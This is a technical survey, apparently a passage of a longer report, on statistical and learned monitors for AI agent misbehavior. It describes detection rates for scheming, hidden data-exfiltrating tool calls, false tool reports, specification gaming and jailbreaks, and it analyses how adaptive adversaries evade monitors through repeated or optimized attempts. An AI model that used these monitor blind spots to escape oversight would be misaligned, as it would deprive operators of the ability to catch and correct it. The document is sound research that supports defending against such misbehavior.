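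The drawback is that misbehavior also enters the reference set. Vovk and colleagues saw the capital stop growing in some tests because the red wines had come to count as normal. An alarm here also means only that the stream has changed, and new customers or a new version of the agent can cause one as easily as new misbehavior. Gao, Wang and Yu tracked the quality of 50 agents hourly in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*, and their prediction ranges widened by 35% after new releases before narrowing again.

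A growing reference set does not help if successive scores overlap. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied models that forecast 96 time steps ahead, so the outcomes used to score two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values. In a simulation where nothing had changed, a betting test with a 5% false-alarm limit raised a false alarm in two or three of 60 runs when the outcomes did not overlap, and in 58 or 59 when they did. Using only every 96th forecast made the test valid again. An agent monitor that scores the last 96 steps after each new step would have a similar problem.

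Han and colleagues also found that a monitor can miss a lasting change if its forecaster keeps learning. The forecaster adjusted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. This is a good reason to score agents with a frozen model as well as an updated one.

Steps within a single agent run are rarely exchangeable, but the operator can still use the bets without relying on Ville's inequality. The operator scores each run by the highest capital it reaches, then ranks that score among those of at least 99 other ordinary runs. The step p-values must come from a separate set of runs. The false-alarm guarantee then depends on whole runs being exchangeable, as in any conformal test, and the method needs no labelled failures.

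### Detecting a new source of attacks

Qian and colleagues asked whether a stream of jailbreak prompts comes from an attack method that nobody has catalogued. They define a source as one attack method used against one model. The hypothesis they test is that the current prompts come from *one of the known sources*:

H₀: Q is one of P₁, …, P_K

where Q is the distribution of the current prompts and P₁ to P_K are those of the known sources. A switch from one known source to another is therefore not something to detect.

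Their main detector, Persist-3, works on the model's internal activations before the model has answered:

1. Reduce the activations for each prompt to at most 32 numbers, and measure the squared Mahalanobis distance to the average of each known source.
2. Turn each distance into a conformal p-value, using calibration prompts from that source. A prompt now has K p-values.
3. For each source, average −log p over the last ten prompts.
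4. Take the smallest of the K averages. This is the evidence against the known source that fits best.
5. Raise an alarm if the result is at or above a threshold τ for three prompts in a row.

Step 4 takes the minimum because a stream from one known source looks very unusual compared with the other known sources. Suppose recent prompts have p-values around 0.5 for one of two known sources and 0.01 for the other. The averages are about 0.7 and 4.6, so the minimum is 0.7 and there is no alarm. If the p-values are instead around 0.03 and 0.01, the minimum is 3.5, which raises an alarm at the main experiment's threshold of 2.556. That threshold corresponds to a typical p-value of about 8% for the best-fitting source.

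Persist-3 comes with a theorem about detection, which is unusual for a method that has no data on the novel source. Let μ_k be the average of −log p_k for prompts from the new source, and let Δ_k = μ_k − τ be the margin by which it exceeds the threshold. If the margin is positive for every known source, then once 12 prompts from the new source have arrived,

P(alarm) ≥ 1 − L · Σ exp(−2W·Δ_k² / b_k²)

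The sum runs over the known sources, W is the window length (ten prompts), L is the number of crossings in a row (three), and b_k is the logarithm of one plus the number of calibration prompts. The smallest margin dominates, so a new source that resembles even one known source is hard to detect.

The separation condition plays the same role as the gap between ordinary and novel data in the learnability theorems, and an operator can't check it before the new source appears. The bound is also loose. With ten known sources and 99 calibration prompts for each, it falls below zero for a window of ten prompts unless every margin exceeds 1.9. To exceed that margin, nearly every new prompt would have to be more unusual than all the calibration prompts of every source, because −log p can't be higher than 4.6 with that many calibration prompts. With a margin of 1, a 90% guarantee requires a window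 of 61 prompts.

The theorem on false alarms is similarly weak. The three overlapping windows contain 30 values but only 12 different prompts, and the bound treats them as about 11 independent values. In the same example, the bound limits the chance of a false alarm at any given moment to about 7%, which is too high to be useful over a stream of 1,000 prompts. In practice the threshold comes from testing on streams from known sources, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove a false-alarm rate.

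The experiments are more encouraging. They covered 330 configurations of four models, two datasets and eleven attack methods, with one method held out each time. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts. Some streams switched to the held-out method halfway, others switched to another known source, and the rest stayed with one known source. Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, and SR-RAW, which does the same without raising the p-values.

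| Detector | New sources detected | Alarms on streams from one known source | Alarms after a switch between known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW, whole stream | 64.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% |
| SR-DKW, last ten prompts | 37.7% | – | 0.3% |
| SR-RAW, whole stream | 72.0% | 8 of 1,835 | 0% |

Memory helps, since SR-DKW did 27 points worse when limited to the last ten prompts. The 95% intervals are 34% to 63% for Persist-3 and 49% to 79% for SR-DKW, which is wide because there were only eleven attack methods. Memory also makes false alarms more likely on longer streams. In a separate test with fixed thresholds, SR-DKW raised false alarms on none of the 40-prompt streams but on 14.8% of the 1,000-prompt streams. For Persist-3, the rate rose from 0.05% to 1.0%.

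Across the eleven methods, the smallest margin had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate. This supports the idea that a new source is missed because it is close to a known one. But the high correlation is not very surprising, because the margin is an average of the same numbers that the detector compares with its threshold. Computing the margin also required prompts from the held-out source.

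Qian and colleagues replayed recorded prompts to test the detectors as additions to an existing guardrail. The guardrail alone intercepted 39.7% of successful attacks, compared with 47.1% when Persist-3 was added and 49.7% when SR-DKW was added. But the system also sent an extra 8% to 11% of the prompts in those streams for stricter review.

These results are for prompts, not agents' actions. Every prompt in the streams was an attack, so real traffic would first need a separate step to pick out the attacks. An operator could try using types of ordinary task as the known sources, but a single source has to explain all ten recent observations. Persist-3 raised alarms on 61% of streams that alternated between known sources every five prompts, compared with 2.7% when they alternated every 40. Traffic from many customers would therefore have to be separated by customer before testing. Harmful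 steps scattered among ordinary ones would also be hard to detect. When known and unknown sources alternated every three prompts, Persist-3 detected only 8% of the unknown segments, compared with 45% when they alternated every 12.

### A limit on released errors

Betting can also show that something is safe enough. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital whose AI model answers clinical questions. An automatic verifier checks each answer, for example for a wrong dosage, and the hospital's contract says that at most 5% of the answers it releases may fail. The method bounds

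R_T = released answers that failed by time T / all answers released by time T

This is the share among *released* answers, which CORA's budget for phone agents did not limit, and it is for this one hospital rather than an average over many. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, R_T stays below 5% plus a margin at all times simultaneously. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of answers released, so the guarantee is loose at the start.

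The model gives each answer an uncertainty score, and the hospital releases the answers below a threshold. For each of 15 possible thresholds, a separate gambler bets against the hypothesis that this threshold is *unsafe*. If the threshold would release the answer, the capital changes by a factor of

1 + 0.05·λ if the answer passes, and 1 − 0.95·λ if it fails

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the capital by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525, so one failure cancels the gain from 26 passes. For δ = 5%, the capital has to reach about 490 to allow for the 15 thresholds, which takes about 250 passes in a row. The hospital then uses the most permissive threshold that has reached this level, and releases nothing until one has.

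The data need not be exchangeable, and the model may learn between rounds. But the proof requires that less certain answers fail more often and that failure rates drift only slowly. In 480 replayed streams of medical, legal, financial and other questions, the failure rate never exceeded its limit. At the main settings, the method released 53% of the answers on average. When Khosravi and Huo arranged the questions in the most difficult orders they could construct, the failure rate again stayed within the limit, but in nine of 16 cases the method released no answers.

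The verifier is the weak point for novel misbehavior. An answer that harms a patient in a way the verifier does not check counts as a pass and raises the gambler's capital. Khosravi and Huo say that such harms need other safeguards.

### Copies of the same agent

Calibration and betting both become less informative when runs influence one another. Copies of an agent share a model and often a task, and the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face were also reading each other's messages. If each pair of m runs has a correlation of ρ, an average over them is only as precise as an average over

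m_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent runs. With 700 runs, a correlation of 0.01 leaves 88 effective runs and a correlation of 0.1 leaves ten. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

Suppose an operator tests a detector on a simulated attack by 700 copies of an agent, and it flags half of them. If the copies were independent, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1 between copies, it would be 16 points, so the true rate for attacks of this kind could easily be 25% or 75%.

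Correlation between runs can also make a detector much less likely to catch at least one run in an attack. A detector that catches 5% of harmful runs would almost certainly catch at least one of 700 independent ones. If the runs in each attack always score alike, it misses all 700 in 95% of attacks. Between these extremes, the chance of missing every run depends on how the detection rate varies from one attack to the next. If that rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5% and a correlation of 0.1 between runs, the detector misses every run in about 14% of attacks.

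False alarms arrive in bursts for the same reason. When an operator gives 700 copies the same unfamiliar but harmless task, the monitor may flag all of them at once. Correlation between runs also increases false alarms in a test that adds up evidence over the group. A correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance of a sum over 700 runs by eight, so a nominal 5% test raises false alarms about 28% of the time. A larger calibration set reduces the correlation that Bates and colleagues found between p-values, but not the correlation between the runs themselves.

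The safest unit is therefore the whole group. The operator can compute one score for each deployment of 700 copies, such as the share of runs with a p-value below 1%, and rank it among the scores of earlier deployments. Dependence between runs in the same group then doesn't break the guarantee, but the calibration set consists of deployments instead of runs. With 12 earlier deployments, which contain 8,400 runs, the smallest possible p-value is still 1/13, or 7.7%.

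## How often detectors catch held-out kinds of misbehavior

Few operators will have the data or assumptions to prove a miss rate for new harm, but they can estimate one by building a detector without data on one kind of misbehavior, then measuring how much of that kind it catches. Published results differ widely, partly because researchers use "unseen" for three different tests.

### New models, new tasks and new misbehavior

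Researchers can test a detector on a new model, a new task or a new kind of misbehavior, but only the last gives evidence of whether the detector would catch harm that nobody has seen.

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested their monitor on models it had not been trained on. The monitor reads a language model's attention maps, which record how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. They trained it on labelled hallucinations (statements that the source material does not support) from five models and tested it on a sixth. Over six such tests, its AUROC averaged 69.4%, compared with 59.8% for a simple score based on token probabilities. Two other trained monitors did no better than chance. This could save developers from labelling new data for every model they release. But the tests did not hold out a kind of misbehavior, because the monitor was both trained and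 tested on hallucinations. A similar test on jailbreaks did not even vary the attack, since every harmful request ended with the same attack string.

If the scores of good and bad outputs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 69% would catch only about 5% of the bad outputs at a threshold that flagged 1% of the good ones.

Liu and colleagues trained TrajAD on runs in mathematics, reasoning, coding and web browsing, then tested it on agents that act in simulated physical surroundings. Its F1 score was 83.1%, compared with 70.9% for the same model without the training and 83.8% for a version also trained on the new domain. It was worse than that version at finding the step where a run went wrong (38.3% against 52.5%). However, every domain had the same three types of anomaly. The researchers made all the anomalous runs by planting an error in a correct run and having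 a language model write the rest, while the normal runs were the originals. Some of TrajAD's success on the new domain may therefore come from recognizing that language model's style.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) is harder to classify as a held-out test. Its detector learned to score runs from 5,752 good runs and no bad ones, but the threshold for flagging a run depended on bad runs that GPT-5 had made by inserting wrong steps into good ones. The detector flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from teams of agents.

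These high scores may not show that the detector recognizes new failures, because neither collection contains normal runs and a detector that flags everything would score 100% on both. The published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 5% on runs from the detector's own training sources. But the outside logs came from different systems, so the detector may have flagged many of them only because they differed from its training data.

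*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a kind of misbehavior left out of its training data. The monitor was a small language model fine-tuned on up to 153,581 labelled examples. The misbehavior was specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how others judge its work. Before fine-tuning, the monitor missed 49% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. After training on the full dataset, it missed 70%. After training only on insecure code, it caught all the insecure code in the test but missed 86% of the specification gaming.

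So training on known harm made the monitor worse at finding new harm, or at least more reluctant to report it. Training on the full dataset also lowered false alarms overall, and a monitor that only answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust so that detection can be compared at equal false-alarm rates. When trained on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the monitor instead missed little misbehavior of any kind, but it also flagged 64% to 93% of the good answers.

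### The MOOD benchmark

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026, covers many more new kinds of misbehavior. It is the benchmark for which Feng and colleagues set their 1% threshold on safe conversations.

Failures that are new to an existing guard model are hard to find, because developers train these models on huge safety datasets. Any newly published failure will probably end up in the next dataset. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from a public collection of requests to AI assistants. One language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged which replies were unsafe. The researchers kept seven known failures out of this set and used them as tests.

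The table shows the share of each kind of failure that two monitors caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Both use the Gemma 2 9B model. One is a guard model alone, and the other adds two measures of unfamiliarity, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

| Held-out failure | What the assistant does | Guard model alone | With both measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Steers the user toward choices that harm them | 82.7% | 89.7% |
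| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised as a code or a story | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and hides it in its reply | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly takes an action, such as emailing out user data | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False tool reports | Claims that a failed or impossible tool call worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
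| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| *Familiar harm, for comparison* | *Gives the kinds of unsafe reply found in training* | *90.8%* | *91.1%* |

Feng and colleagues report that average detection rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but these averages include the familiar harm in the last row. Over the seven held-out failures alone, average detection rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

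These averages combine very different results. The monitors caught a good share of four failures and almost none of the other three. Feng and colleagues tried nine monitors on this model, and each caught less than 20% of both kinds of tool deception and of the insecure code. The guard model did worse on false tool reports and insecure code than flagging 1% of all conversations at random.

In one example of a hidden tool call, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number. The assistant first emails the user's profile and conversation history to somebody else, then correctly answers that it is. The answer is harmless, and the conversation looks like any other request to a calculator. Tool calls in the training data always succeeded and counted as safe, so Feng and colleagues think the guard model learned to treat all tool calls as safe. Hidden tool calls and false tool reports are the two failures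 in MOOD that most resemble agent misbehavior, while the rest mainly concern what a chatbot writes.

### How new were the seven failures?

The monitors are built on language models whose pretraining data surely included text about flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that this exposure matters little, because a guard model learns what to classify as unsafe mostly from its later training. The very low detection rates for three of the failures support this argument.

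Feng and colleagues also had a language model search samples of the training data for each failure. In the guard model's training set, it found matches in less than 3% of the conversations for six of the seven failures, and in 7.8% for controlling replies. They attribute most of these matches to errors by the searching model, but the monitors also caught controlling replies more often than any other failure, so this failure may have been less new than the others.

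Choosing how much weight to give unfamiliarity could have been another source of leakage. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_unfamiliar(x)

and a researcher who tried many values of λ on the held-out failures could pick one that happened to suit them. Feng and colleagues instead used the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar harm at 1% false alarms. An operator could follow the same rule, since it needs no examples of new harm.

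Two other methods did badly. The first trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores, in the hope that the scores would differ on anything new. The scores nearly always agreed, and the published average fell slightly, to 37.1%. The second asked a language model to rate how well each conversation followed a set of written principles. It reached 18.2% on Gemma 2 9B and 0% on the five other models tested. The raters sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst rating, no threshold can flag anything without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

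### What the extra detection costs

At a false-alarm limit of 1%, adding the two measures improved detection about as much as doubling the limit would have. The guard model reached a published average of 45.7% with both measures at 1%, and 44.1% without them at 2%. The measures helped less at a stricter limit of 0.5%, where they raised the average from 33.7% to 35.5%. An operator with millions of runs would want a limit well below 0.5%.

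In the Swahili test, the number of false alarms depended heavily on which measure the monitor used:

| Monitor | Average detection, including familiar harm | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

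Perplexity gave most of the gain at a small fraction of the cost, so it may be the better choice for an operator whose users change often.

The formula for Mahalanobis distance may explain why 20 examples helped so much. Suppose the detector learned from n conversations, and Swahili text lies far from them in a direction where they hardly vary. Adding 20 Swahili examples raises the variance in that direction, which limits Swahili's distance there to about √(n/20), however far away it was before. If n is 60,000, the limit is about 55, and Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as the typical range of total distances.

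But after the repair, harmful conversations in Swahili would no longer stand out for their language either, and the monitor would depend more on the guard model to catch them. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged average of 44.8% does not show whether the repair made them harder to detect.

### Does training on more kinds of harm help?

Commercial guard models train on far more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains, and this variety might help them detect new kinds as well. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the seven failures to the training data and measured detection of the others.

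For each held-out failure, the researchers compared two ways of training guard models on the other six. In the first, they trained six separate models, one per failure, and counted a conversation as detected if any of them flagged it. In the second, they trained a single model on all six failures together. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because some of the failures are alike. A guard model that has seen hidden tool calls, for example, will probably do better on false tool reports, but that would be little evidence that variety helps. Both arrangements can benefit from such similarities, but only the single model can learn from the combination of failures.

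| Held-out failure | Original guard model | Any of six separate models | One model trained on all six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

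Training on varied data clearly helped with detecting scheming and hidden tool calls. For most other failures, the single model did about as well as the six separate ones or slightly worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that training on varied data is not a reliable solution by itself.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, though, because the six separate models each have a 1% false-alarm rate and together could flag up to 6% of safe conversations. When the single model ties with them, it may be the better monitor.

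The single model caught an average of 51.8% across the seven failures, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both measures of unfamiliarity. For an operator who can get examples of more kinds of harm, collecting them looks like a better use of effort than measuring unfamiliarity, at least on this model. Feng and colleagues do not report testing the two approaches together.

Results on other models were less consistent. Training on a wider variety of failures improved detection of scheming on all six models. On Qwen2.5 32B, however, training on hidden tool calls alone raised detection of false tool reports from 0.6% to 27.6%, while training on all six other failures raised it only to 7.3%. Detectors still rarely caught insecure code, flagging at most 10.2% of it on any model.

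### Do larger models detect more?

The benchmark covers two families of language models. For Qwen2.5, the published averages rose steadily with size:

| Number of parameters | Guard model alone | With both measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| 7 billion | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| 32 billion | 36.0% | 43.5% |

The smallest model with both measures did slightly better than a guard model 20 times its size, so the measures can improve a monitor without making it larger. Feng and colleagues expect the trend to continue in larger models.

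The Gemma 2 results give them less support. With both measures added, the average rose from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8% at 27 billion. They suspect the largest model needed different training settings, which is plausible but untested.

The gains came almost entirely from failures that the small models already partly caught. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with both measures detected only 0.8% of false tool reports, 0.1% of hidden tool calls and 0.5% of the insecure code. Much larger models may do better, but these results don't suggest that a larger monitor will detect a kind of harm that a small one misses completely just because of its size.

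### Looking for unusual reasoning inside the model

MOOD's Mahalanobis score uses the activations of a separate guard model. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, instead uses the activations of the model that may be misbehaving, because a model can produce an ordinary-looking answer in an unusual way. The operator records the model's activations on tasks where its answers are trustworthy, then flags later answers whose activations differ. The operator doesn't need to understand the activations or guess in advance what the misbehavior will be.

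To test the idea, researchers need a model that reaches some of its answers in a bad way, and they need to know which ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. For example, Bob's rule for whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants is to say yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. Their detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 95%.

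However, every prompt with a faulty rule contained the name Bob, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that a prompt did not mention Alice. Researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, and the University of California, Santa Cruz, made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). They used 16 names for each character. The trusted data contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained the hardest quarter, with 12 new names for each character, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have flagged Alice's questions too. These changes lowered the AUROC or left it unchanged on all but one task.

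Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral 7B and 74.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, these correspond to catching about 15% and 8% of the bad answers at a 1% false alarm rate. The earlier AUROC of 95% would correspond to catching about half of them.

A detector that also had access to the unlabelled test answers reached 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. Johnston and colleagues compare this to collecting examples of bad behavior as they occur and gradually improving the detector. This approach would not help an operator who has to catch a behavior the first time it happens.

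Averages again hide large differences between tasks. In this table, "typical" is the mean over all the detectors that the researchers tried, and "best" is the highest AUROC that any of them reached:

| Task | Mistral, typical | Mistral, best | Llama, typical | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100% | 92.1% | 100% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
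| Sentiment of reviews | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |

An operator could not count on the "best" figures, because choosing the best detector requires knowing which answers were bad.

Detectors also scored near chance on some other tasks with Llama, but the model had never learned to follow Bob's rule on those tasks, so there was no misbehavior to find. Llama did learn the rule on the city populations task, but Alice's correct answer was yes for all the easy questions and no for all the hard ones, so ordinary behavior in the test was unlike anything in the trusted data. The sentiment task has neither problem. Bob calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Both models learned to do this, but the typical detector still could not tell when they were doing it.

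### Why no detector worked on every task

Johnston and colleagues tried a wide range of detectors, but most made the same distinctions. Across tasks and network layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a method based on nearby examples. It correlated at 0.99 with that of a method that counts internal features never active in the trusted data, so an operator gains little by running all three instead of one.

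Methods that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed, but simply combining them with the activation-based methods did not improve the results.

Success depended largely on how far apart the model itself kept the two ways of answering. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

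separation = (distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob)² / total variance of the activations

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator can't check the separation in advance, just as they can't check the gap in the learnability theorems.

It is also unclear whether the successful detectors were responding to misbehavior or to Bob-like names. They separated Alice from Bob about as well on questions where both give the same answer as on questions where their answers differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection should do this, since Bob's rule is faulty even when it gives the right answer, but a detector that only recognized the names would do it too. On modular addition, the typical detector reached an AUROC of 87.8% even though Mistral hardly changed its behavior for Bob. That detector must have been responding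 to something other than misbehavior, most likely the names.

### How many kinds would prove a detection rate?

Suppose a detector catches a share c of all the kinds of misbehavior that could occur, where catching a kind means, say, flagging at least half of its cases. If a benchmark's k kinds were independent random draws from all of these, the detector would catch every one of them with probability

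cᵏ

For k = 7, this is below 5% whenever c is below 65%. A perfect result on seven kinds would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the detector catches at least 65% of kinds. To show that it catches at least 95%, the benchmark would need 59 kinds without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This is the rule of three again, applied to kinds instead of incidents. With one miss, the benchmark would need 93 kinds.

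No monitor in MOOD came close to perfect. With both measures added, the Gemma 2 9B monitor flagged at least half the cases for four of the seven failures. By the same reasoning, this shows that it catches at least 23% of kinds of misbehavior.

The average detection rate is just as uncertain. The seven test sets contain 10,235 conversations, enough to measure each rate precisely. But they provide only seven observations, ranging from 0.6% to 89.7%, for predicting the detection rate on the next kind of misbehavior. A standard 95% interval around their average of 39.2% runs from about 5% to 74%. The gain from adding the two measures averages 7.9 percentage points over the seven failures, with an interval from roughly zero to 16 points. The small number of observations also explains Persist-3's wide intervals.

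### The kinds in a benchmark are not random draws

All these figures assume that kinds of misbehavior are sampled at random, but no benchmark samples them that way. Researchers can hold out only failures they already know about. Feng and colleagues based their controlling replies on a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife, and most of their other failures on published research. Benchmarks, like incident logs, leave out the kinds that nobody has noticed.

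The failures must also be easy to produce in large numbers and to label reliably. Yang and colleagues accepted an example of specification gaming only if two experts agreed on it and it could be paired with a good answer to the same request. This rule makes the test trustworthy but excludes the ambiguous cases that a monitor would probably find hardest.

The kinds are also not independent. MOOD's two forms of tool deception are so similar that training on one helps with the other. If we count them as one kind, a perfect result would show that the detector catches at least 61% of kinds, instead of 65%. Splitting jailbreaks into a dozen attack methods would also inflate the count. The share of kinds caught can also differ from the share of incidents caught, and one kind may cause most of the damage.

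A benchmark also becomes less informative as developers use it to choose between monitors. Suppose 20 developers each build a monitor that catches 80% of kinds, with results independent across kinds and monitors. Each monitor has a 21% chance of catching all seven kinds in a benchmark, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the winner advertises its perfect score, that score is little evidence of how it would perform on an eighth kind.

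The guard model detected 0% of the insecure code. That result alone disproves any claim that the model generalizes to all new harm, regardless of how the researchers chose their seven failures.

An operator could get something closer to a random sample by freezing a detector and testing it on each new kind of harm discovered afterwards. People would have to find some of these without the detector's help. If one new kind appeared every month, collecting 59 would take almost five years, and by then the operator would surely have replaced the agents the detector was built to monitor.

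## What happens when misbehavior is chosen to avoid detection

The held-out tests used failures that researchers had collected without trying to evade the detector, but some people will try to evade it. A user can give an agent malicious instructions, an outsider can plant text for the agent to read, and the agent itself may pursue a goal that its operator would not approve. Any of the three is an adaptive adversary if they use what they know about the detector to choose the agent's behavior.

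### From the average to the worst case

When misbehavior comes from a fixed distribution, the miss rate is an average over that distribution. An adversary, however, picks the run. Let H be the set of all runs that achieve the intended harm and that the adversary can bring about. To be sure of stopping the adversary, the detector needs

S(x) > t for every run x in H

where S is the score and t the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to copy a customer database out of a company, and the detector flags 999 of them. An agent that picks a way at random is caught 99.9% of the time, but an adversary who knows the remaining one is never caught. The impossibility proofs showed that such a gap can exist. An adversary has a reason to look for it.

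The conformal limit on false alarms still holds when misbehavior is chosen to avoid detection, because its proof involves only ordinary runs. But it holds only if the adversary does not alter the ordinary runs or the calibration set. An outsider who plants odd text on a page that many agents read could make ordinary runs look unusual. Anyone who deliberately adds misbehavior to the calibration set can lower the detection rate, as accidental contamination does.

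None of the limits on the miss rate holds when an adversary chooses misbehavior to avoid detection. For example, an operator who calibrates on 99 harmful runs can keep the miss rate at 5% for new runs from the same source, but an adversary's run does not come from that source, because it was chosen for its low score. The same objection applies to estimates that compare clean and mixed traffic, and to calibration on one-of-a-kind incidents.

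### Repeated tries

An adversary who doesn't know what will get through can simply keep trying. If the detector catches 95% of tries and there are 50 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the first alarm ends the attempts, the adversary succeeds only when the very first try gets through, so the chance falls to 5%.

The 92% figure applies if each try has the same 5% chance regardless of the others, alarms have no consequences, and one undetected run is enough to do the harm. The 5% figure applies if somebody acts on every alarm before the next try, the action stops the adversary and not just one account or copy of the agent, and the adversary couldn't practice somewhere else first.

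Most real cases lie in between. Let m be the miss rate, n the number of tries, and s the probability that an alarm ends the attempts. The chance of success is

m · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − m)·(1 − s)

| Chance that an alarm ends the attempts | Adversary's chance of success in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 0% | 92% |

False alarms also matter because they can discourage operators from acting on alarms. In the example of a million runs, only one alarm in 200 was real. Shutting out a customer at every alarm would shut out 199 innocent customers for each guilty one, so an operator would probably let most alarms pass. Fewer false alarms would make it practical to act on each one, which could help more than a higher detection rate.

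Attempts to evade detection are rarely independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts, and the beta distribution that described the 700 copies of an agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%, compared with 92% for independent attempts. But an adversary who learns from each alarm can succeed more often than independent attempts would. An adversary with a copy of the detector can test every attempt in private, so the operator sees only the run that works.

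The miss rate also depends on how much effort the adversary puts in. For language models, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, measured miss rates from 0.5% to 20.8% for a monitor OpenAI formerly used, depending on how much they optimized the attacks. An adversary who could make 50 independent attempts without consequences would get at least one past the monitor 22% of the time at the lower rate and almost always at the higher one.

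### The record on image detectors

Image detectors have been tested this way for longer, partly because researchers can state exactly how much an adversary may change a picture. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) used 11 networks and three image datasets, and assumed the adversary had full access to the network. Detectors that caught close to 85% of unfamiliar images missed up to 99.8% of them after the adversary made small changes to get the images accepted.

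In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness. They also altered familiar images to look unfamiliar. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each detector missed, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and a threshold that accepted 95% of them.

| Detector | Missed, unaltered images | Missed, altered images |
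|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.0% | 89.8% |
| Best detector without robust training | 4.2% | 99.0% |
| Best detector with robust training | 4.5% | 41.6% |

The detector that did best on unaltered images became almost useless on altered ones, probably in part because the threshold had to be loose enough to accept altered familiar images too. Robust training, which trains the network on the worst small changes the researchers could find to both familiar images and outliers, cut the miss rate by more than half. But a detector that misses 42% of altered images is still easy to beat with a few tries.

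Robust training helped much more on some datasets than on others. The same detector missed 0.7% of altered images when the familiar images were traffic signs, but 88.5% when they came from CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images in the traffic-sign test were other kinds of photograph that looked nothing like signs, so the CIFAR-100 result is probably the better guide for agents.

Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish attacks on the detector from attacks on the classifier it protects. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors, including energy, against the second kind of attack. They altered familiar images until the classifier mislabeled them, then checked whether the detectors flagged the altered images. They judged all 16 detectors inadequate.

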